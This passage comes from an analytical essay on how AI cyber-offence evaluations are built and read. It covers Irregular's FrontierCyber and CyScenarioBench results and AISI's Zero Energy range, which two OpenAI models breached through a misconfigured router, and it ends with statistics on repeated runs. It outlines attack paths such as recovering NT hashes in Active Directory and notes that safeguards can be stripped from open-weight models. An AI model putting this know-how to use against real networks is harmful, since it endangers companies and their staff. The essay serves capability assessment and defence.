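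Chance could explain some of this. If each percentage is the share of a band's challenges that the model solved, the totals imply between 35 and 49 Easy challenges, with the rest mostly in Medium and Hard. With bands of that size, a difference as large as Astra's nine points between Medium and Hard would arise by chance about one time in four or five if the two bands were equally difficult. Sol's differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

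Astra's 63% on Easy is too far above its other results to be luck, so the challenges rated Easy were easier for Astra. But they were no easier for Sol. A product's difficulty must therefore depend on the attacker as well as on the product's features. Perhaps most of the Easy challenges required something that Sol did badly, while Sol's successes came from a few kinds of target that suited it.

The kind of target seems to matter. In a separate OpenAI test of 22 pieces of software, Astra broke four of five runtimes (programs that run other code) but only five of 14 programs that read files. Sol broke one runtime and nothing else.

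Ratings based on a product's features can also miss the particular flaw that determines whether an attack succeeds. A heavily defended phone may have one neglected component, while a simple file converter may have no flaw that lets an attacker reach the objective.

Irregular recommends judging ability across the whole set of challenges because individual difficulty ratings can be wrong. Random errors partly cancel out across the set, but errors remain if the method misjudges a whole category, such as by rating every attack on a phone as harder than it is. Adding more phone challenges would then make the result look more precise without making it more accurate.

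Astra and Sol each failed all seven Elite challenges. If Elite challenges were no harder than Hard ones, Astra would fail all seven about 3% of the time and Sol about 27% of the time. Elite challenges are therefore probably harder than Hard ones for Astra, but Sol's failures are very weak evidence that they are harder for Sol.

Astra's 39% on Hard is therefore weak evidence of how advanced its attacks are. The attacks themselves are better evidence, because an expert can examine what the model had to discover and how it got past the defences.

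### The same models on prepared networks

The September evaluation also included two sets of tests on networks built by Irregular. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes the longer tests. Irregular studies a real intrusion, works out what decisions the attacker faced, and arranges them in an attack tree, a diagram of the alternative steps that could lead to the goal. It then builds a new network to match the tree.

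The routes are therefore predefined, though the most complex scenarios have several possible paths. The networks include misconfigurations, old systems and simulated employees whom the agent can try to deceive, and in some scenarios the agent has to find a password in a meeting recording. This is a more serious attempt to imitate an untidy company than a single chain of steps, but someone still chose which weaknesses to include, and Irregular acknowledges an "unavoidable artificiality". The scenarios are private, so outsiders can't check how many branches lead to the objective and how many are dead ends.

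The Network Attack Simulation tasks are much narrower. They cover network mapping, protocols, firewalls and file servers, and are part of a set of 22 that Irregular calls "well-scoped, single-objective tasks". Judging by that description, their authors almost certainly worked out the solutions in advance.

| Test | Route | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, share solved | None planted | 38% | 15% |
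| CyScenarioBench, average success | Predefined, sometimes several | 59% | 27% |
| Network Attack Simulation, average success | Probably predefined | 100% | 94% |

Both models did better where the designers had prepared a route, but the differences can't be attributed to planting because almost everything else about the tests changes too. FrontierCyber challenges often require finding a new flaw in a mature product that other researchers have already searched. In a company network with misconfigurations, an agent may get further by finding a password and recognising where it works. The short tasks also leave fewer opportunities to go wrong than a long scenario.

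The designers also decide how hard the prepared tests are. Irregular could lower Astra's 59% by building harder scenarios, without changing how it plants the routes. If the scenarios were hard enough, the first two rows would switch places.

The measures also differ slightly, because the FrontierCyber figures are counts of solved challenges, while the other two are success rates averaged over attempts. On CyScenarioBench, Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once and Sol solved six. Using these counts makes the difference from FrontierCyber look much larger.

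The short tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation are a closer comparison because, like FrontierCyber, they mainly involve finding and exploiting flaws in software. Astra averaged 100% on these tasks and Sol 85%. The gap between these scores and the FrontierCyber scores is even wider, at 62 points for Astra and 70 for Sol, but it doesn't isolate the effect of planting, because a small prepared exercise is also a much easier target than a current phone. To isolate that effect, testers would have to keep the software, objective and budget the same.

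Which of the three tests shows the largest improvement from Sol to Astra depends on how improvement is measured. Irregular names FrontierCyber, where Astra's success rate was 2.5 times Sol's, compared with 2.2 times on CyScenarioBench. In percentage points, the gain was larger on CyScenarioBench, at 32 compared with 23. The short network tasks left little room for improvement because Sol's success rate was already 94%.

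### Who runs the tests

Irregular is a commercial evaluator that works with the developers whose models it tests. In a press release, Irregular (2025) announced $80 million in funding and millions of dollars in annual revenue, and named OpenAI and Anthropic among its partners. It worked with OpenAI on the September evaluation, and OpenAI included a summary of it in Astra's system card.

It is hard to say which way this would bias the results. A company that depends on developers has a reason not to embarrass them, but a company promoting a new benchmark benefits when the benchmark shows a dramatic change. Irregular did report some undramatic results, such as almost no improvement at avoiding detection (52% for Astra and 51% for Sol).

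The hidden values make it hard to mistake a failure for a success, and the makers of the affected products can confirm the flaws Irregular reports to them. Outsiders have no similar way to check the difficulty ratings.

### A new product is not an old network

A real product in a laboratory configuration lacks the weaknesses that accumulate over years in a network like the one CISA's red team broke into. A fresh copy of a database or a newly prepared phone has no accounts left by former employees, temporary exceptions or reused passwords. FrontierCyber does not yet include networks where the agent must move between machines and accounts, which Irregular lists as a future extension.

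A laboratory setup can also make a product easier to attack than it is in ordinary use. In one challenge, Astra exploited a flaw in a common browser to run its own code, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox. Against an ordinary installation, Astra would have needed another flaw to escape the sandbox.

OpenAI had a similar problem in its own test of Astra against a hardened browser. Astra broke in after 29 hours, but experts then found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

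That second success also shows why failures are hard to interpret when nobody knows the solution. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, whereas OpenAI's test produced one. OpenAI gave Astra the source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents, and the two companies may have used different browsers. Still, with more help or a larger budget, Astra might have found a way into some of the FrontierCyber targets it failed to break.

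A model that scores low on FrontierCyber could still harm an ordinary company. CISA's team gained control of the Windows domain and did not report using any zero-days. The team needed to search other people's files and recognise what was useful. An agent might do this well even if it could never find a new flaw in a database.

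## A hardened network with no planted route

Zero Energy is a whole company network with no planted route, so it tests movement between machines and accounts, which FrontierCyber leaves out. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had reached the range's objective in every run they completed. AISI had not known of any way to reach it.

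### How AISI built it

In July, AISI still described its ranges as hosts, services and vulnerabilities "arranged into sequential attack chains". Zero Energy is instead a hardened network, meaning its builders closed unnecessary openings and switched on strong protections. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises British organisations on cyber security, helped review its security architecture.

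Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, citing a summary by the site Madrobot, reports that the NCSC's review found no complete route to the objective. Such a review can't prove that no route exists, so before the first run the network might have had one route, several or none.

The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security says its network has three separate Active Directory forests, for the corporate network, management, and research and development. An attacker who takes over one forest does not automatically control the others. Staff use single sign-on, where one login opens many services, and administrators have a dedicated workstation for privileged work. If they do that work only there, they can't leave powerful credentials on ordinary machines, as the administrator did in the earlier example. Computers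 sign or encrypt internal traffic, which makes it hard to forge or read, and endpoint protection software blocks suspicious programs.

Each run began on a Kali Linux machine with access to the network but no account in any domain. The agent had to recover the NT hash of the built-in Administrator account in the research domain. An NT hash is a scrambled form of a password that Windows stores, and an attacker can often log in with the hash alone. AISI gave the agents only this objective. Graders can easily check a recovered hash, whatever route the agent took.

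### Results

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, explains that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Neither Mathur nor Help Net Security says how many attempts Sol, the oldest of the three models, made. The number matters because three failures would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, while 12 failures would limit it to about 22%.

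Sol's failures are still easier to interpret than failures on FrontierCyber. Once the Astra models had succeeded, AISI knew that the network could be breached, just as a reference solution would have shown.

Both Astra models scored 100%, so the completion rate can't rank them. GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third of the other model's time and cost about two-fifths as much. But time also depends on how fast OpenAI's computers run each model, and cost also depends on OpenAI's prices. The number of tokens would be a better comparison, but Help Net Security gives it only for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose median run used 73.1 million.

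GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Many headlines used this five-hour figure, but the median run took nearly three times as long. The fastest run is more relevant to how quickly defenders might have to respond, while the median is a better guide to the usual effort.

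### How the agents worked

According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Help Net Security, the agents formed hypotheses about the hardened services and designed experiments to test them. They combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. The work drew on protocol analysis, cryptography and operating system internals. In such an experiment, an agent might send a service two slightly different requests and compare the replies to work out how the service checks them.

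AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges and takes it as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving. But the design of those ranges may partly explain the difference, because a range full of familiar weaknesses gives an agent little reason to do research. An agent that can log in with a stolen password, for example, doesn't need to study the login protocol. AISI could separate the two explanations by running the Astra models on The Last Ones and checking whether they experiment there too. It would also help to know whether Sol tried similar experiments on Zero Energy and failed, or never tried.

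The agents can't have been following a published solution, which was a problem with some results on Hack The Box machines. The range was new, its designers had no solution that could leak, and AISI ran every evaluation without internet access.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded on Zero Energy, although Irregular had seen it break no fully hardened target on FrontierCyber. One possible reason is that a network contains many services, and an attacker can use what it learns from one against another. Zero Energy also turned out to be less hardened than AISI had intended.

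### The fault in the router

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X, according to Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). AISI had to make the prediction without a known solution, as Irregular did with its difficulty ratings, and the prediction was about a stronger network than the one the models attacked.

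AISI meant the agents to start outside the company's network, so they would first have to take over an external machine and use it to reach the internal ones. But the range's misconfigured router let an agent send connections that appeared to come from inside, so the agent could reach protected internal services and domain controllers directly from its Kali machine. AISI calls this a position of "assumed compromise", meaning that the test began as if the attacker had already got into the network.

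Nobody planted this weakness. It resembles the poor separation between outer and inner networks that CISA's red team found, although it came from building the range rather than from years of use. Diario TI reports that AISI's review missed it. The fault remained after AISI had spent months securing a small network, which shows how easily such faults can survive in large ones.

Whether exploiting the fault counts as a legitimate attack depends on what the router represents. If it stands for the company's router, the agents found an unplanned route inside the target network and deserve credit for it. If it only connects the attacker's machine to the range, the fault is in the test equipment. AISI counted the runs as solved but disclosed the fault, so readers can discount those runs if they disagree.

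The main limitation is that the agents did not have to take over an external machine, so their success does not show that they could have broken in from outside.

Most of the attack remained, however. The agents could contact a domain controller, as every employee's workstation can in an ordinary company, but they had no login credentials. They still had to gain control of the most powerful account in the research domain, despite the protections on the internal systems. Real intruders often get inside by other means, as CISA's team did through the web shell, and then face the same kind of problem.

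The agents' position may have been better or worse than that of an intruder on an employee's computer. Such an intruder would usually have the employee's account, which the agents lacked. But internal firewalls might keep the intruder from reaching the research forest, whereas the forged connections may have let the agents past some of those firewalls. AISI plans to isolate parts of the network from each other more strongly in the next version, which suggests it had some concern about this.

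It is also unclear from the completion rates whether the 23 successful runs used several independent routes or all depended on the forged connections. If they all depended on the forged connections, repairing the router could reduce the success rate to zero, or the agents might break in through the external machines and still succeed every time. AISI intends to find out by starting the models both outside and inside the network. If they succeed only from the inside, AISI again won't know whether a route from the outside exists.

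Two other conditions made the network weaker than a fully protected one. AISI turned off a group of Windows protections because they did not work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The group includes Credential Guard, which keeps login secrets in an isolated part of memory. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onward, so the flaws those updates fixed were still open. How much either condition helped the agents depends on which attacks they used.

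Anews reports that the researchers still thought the findings supported placing both Astra models at OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber capability, which concerns developing and carrying out new attacks on protected targets. The fault weakens the evidence that the models can carry out a complete attack from outside, but it has little effect on the evidence that they can develop new attacks, because they still had to develop them after getting past the router.

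### Strong controls without the clutter

A network with no planted route does not necessarily have accumulated weaknesses. Zero Energy was small and new, with no real users and none of the clutter that old systems leave behind. The organisation that CISA's red team attacked was very different:

| | Zero Energy | CISA's case |
|---|---|---|
| History | Five months of construction | Long use, with outdated software and forgotten exceptions |
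| Material left by staff | No real users to leave any | 61 login keys, a password and a certificate in a shared file store |
| Defence | Automated endpoint protection, nobody responding | Security products and a human team that eventually cut off most access |
| How the attackers advanced | Research into protected services | Mostly by finding credentials and recognising where they worked |

The hard part of Zero Energy was probably getting any lead to work at all. An attacker in an old network may have hundreds of leads and has to work out which few are live, which is a different skill. In the earlier calculation, even an agent that never failed a step usually missed the live leads on the untidy Network B. An agent with a perfect record on Zero Energy could therefore still miss them in an old network.

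An agent that fails on Zero Energy can still be dangerous to an ordinary company. Sol never solved the range, but it had solved several scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, whose networks are less tidy. An attacker who can't invent a way around a protected login service may still be able to use a password left in a file.

There is a good argument that clutter would hardly matter to the Astra models. If they can defeat the standard Windows services that almost every company runs, they don't need to search old files for a forgotten password, and dead ends mainly slow down attackers who depend on such mistakes. The same attacks should also work on untidy networks, which run the same services with weaker settings.

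This claim is convincing if the attacks work on current software in its normal configuration, but less so if they needed the router fault, the disabled protections or the missing updates. AISI also points out that most organisations now use cloud services to manage logins, so a network kept entirely on the company's own machines is unusual. An attack on a Windows domain may not give access to accounts held by a cloud provider.

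AISI could measure the effect of clutter by adding expired accounts, useless keys and thousands of old documents to Zero Energy while leaving its defences unchanged. If the agents then took longer or failed more often, the difference would show how much the extra searching hindered them. The designers would have to make sure that the additions did not open a new route, which the router fault shows is hard to do.

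### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Help Net Security reports that he considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could autonomously compromise some British company networks. He bases this on the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he also noted that the test network may be more secure than many real ones.

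Haigh warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. This warning is consistent with his first claim, because an attacker that fails against every well-run network could still break into many badly run ones. He did not estimate what share of companies is vulnerable.

The NCSC's annual report, published a month earlier, supports his view of ordinary networks. Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, blames "years of technical debt" and missing basic protections for weaknesses that AI has exposed, in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* quotes him on vulnerabilities that organisations have "tolerated for far too long". These are accumulated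 weaknesses, and the NCSC probably sees networks with more of them than average, because organisations often contact it after an attack. But it has seen far more real networks than any AI evaluator has.

Zero Energy also did little to test the usual ways into a network. In the annual report, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, the misuse of a valid account or an attack on a remote service. Zero Energy had no employees to deceive or real users whose accounts an attacker could misuse, and the router fault let the agents skip the external machines. Haigh's expectation about real companies therefore relies on the inference that a model that can get past strong controls should also get past weak ones. That is reasonable once an attacker is inside, but the test provides little evidence about whether a model could get in.

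The absence of defenders also matters. According to Diario TI, Haigh thinks such attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run would have given them about 15 hours to respond. A company that took a week to declare an incident, as the one in CISA's case did, would gain little from detecting the attack, but a team watching around the clock might well stop it.

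AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This refers to what the models can do, since better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve the results. It is not a minimum success rate against real companies. Mathur quotes AISI's explanation that a real attacker would also need to get initial access and avoid or outpace any security team, and that the models normally have safeguards and monitoring.

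AISI tested versions without those safeguards, and people who download an open-weight model can often remove its safeguards themselves. Haigh expects open-weight models to have comparable abilities during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they trail the best models by four to six months. That date is uncertain because, as AISI warned in July, the gap it had measured could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

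### Twelve runs on one network

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes don't prove that it would always succeed, even on Zero Energy. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 12 successes in a row is p¹². Setting this equal to 5% gives the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

If the true success rate were below 78%, a perfect record over 12 runs would occur less than one time in 20. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 runs, the corresponding lower bound is 76%. Counting its interrupted run as a failure reduces the bound to 66%.

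These figures apply only to this network under the same conditions, including the faulty router. They don't measure how much success varies from one network to another. Suppose one agent has a 95% chance of success on every network, while a second always breaks into half of all networks and never breaks into the others. If a tester picks one network at random and runs each agent on it 12 times, the first agent has a 54% chance of a perfect score and the second has a 50% chance, so a perfect score barely helps tell them apart. If the tester instead runs each agent once on 12 different randomly chosen networks, the first still has a 54% chance of a perfect score, but the second has only a 1 in 4,096 chance.

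Real agents are probably somewhat like the second. METR's repeated runs mostly ended the same way each time, and so did those on Zero Energy, where two models always succeeded and one never did. When an agent's repeated runs mostly agree, more runs on the same network add little information about how it would do on other networks.

The next table gives the lower bound for the agent's average success rate across a larger group of networks, assuming the tester picks networks at random from that group. Each bound is based on 12 successful runs, divided among a different number of networks.

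| How the tester divides the 12 runs | Lower bound if all succeed |
|---|---|
| 12 runs on one network | 5% |
| Four runs on each of three networks | 37% |
| Two runs on each of six networks | 61% |
| One run on each of 12 networks | 78% |

The bound for a single network is so low because the tester might, by chance, have picked one of the few that the agent can break into. Even a bound of 5% isn't justified for Zero Energy, because AISI did not pick it at random. Its strong controls probably make it harder to break into than most company networks, while its small size and lack of defenders make it easier.

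Testers repeat runs on one network because another run is cheaper and faster than building another network. At the median cost per run, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000, and Diario TI reports that AISI tested the model over four days in November. Building 12 networks like Zero Energy one after another, at five months each, would take five years.

Automatic generation is much faster, but it may not produce the right kind of variety. The networks that Jiang and colleagues generated all follow one template and have a planted route. Testers could also make variants of Zero Energy with the router repaired or the missing protections switched on, to measure how much each condition affected the result. But these variants would share most of the original's design and software, so testers would learn little about how success varies between companies.
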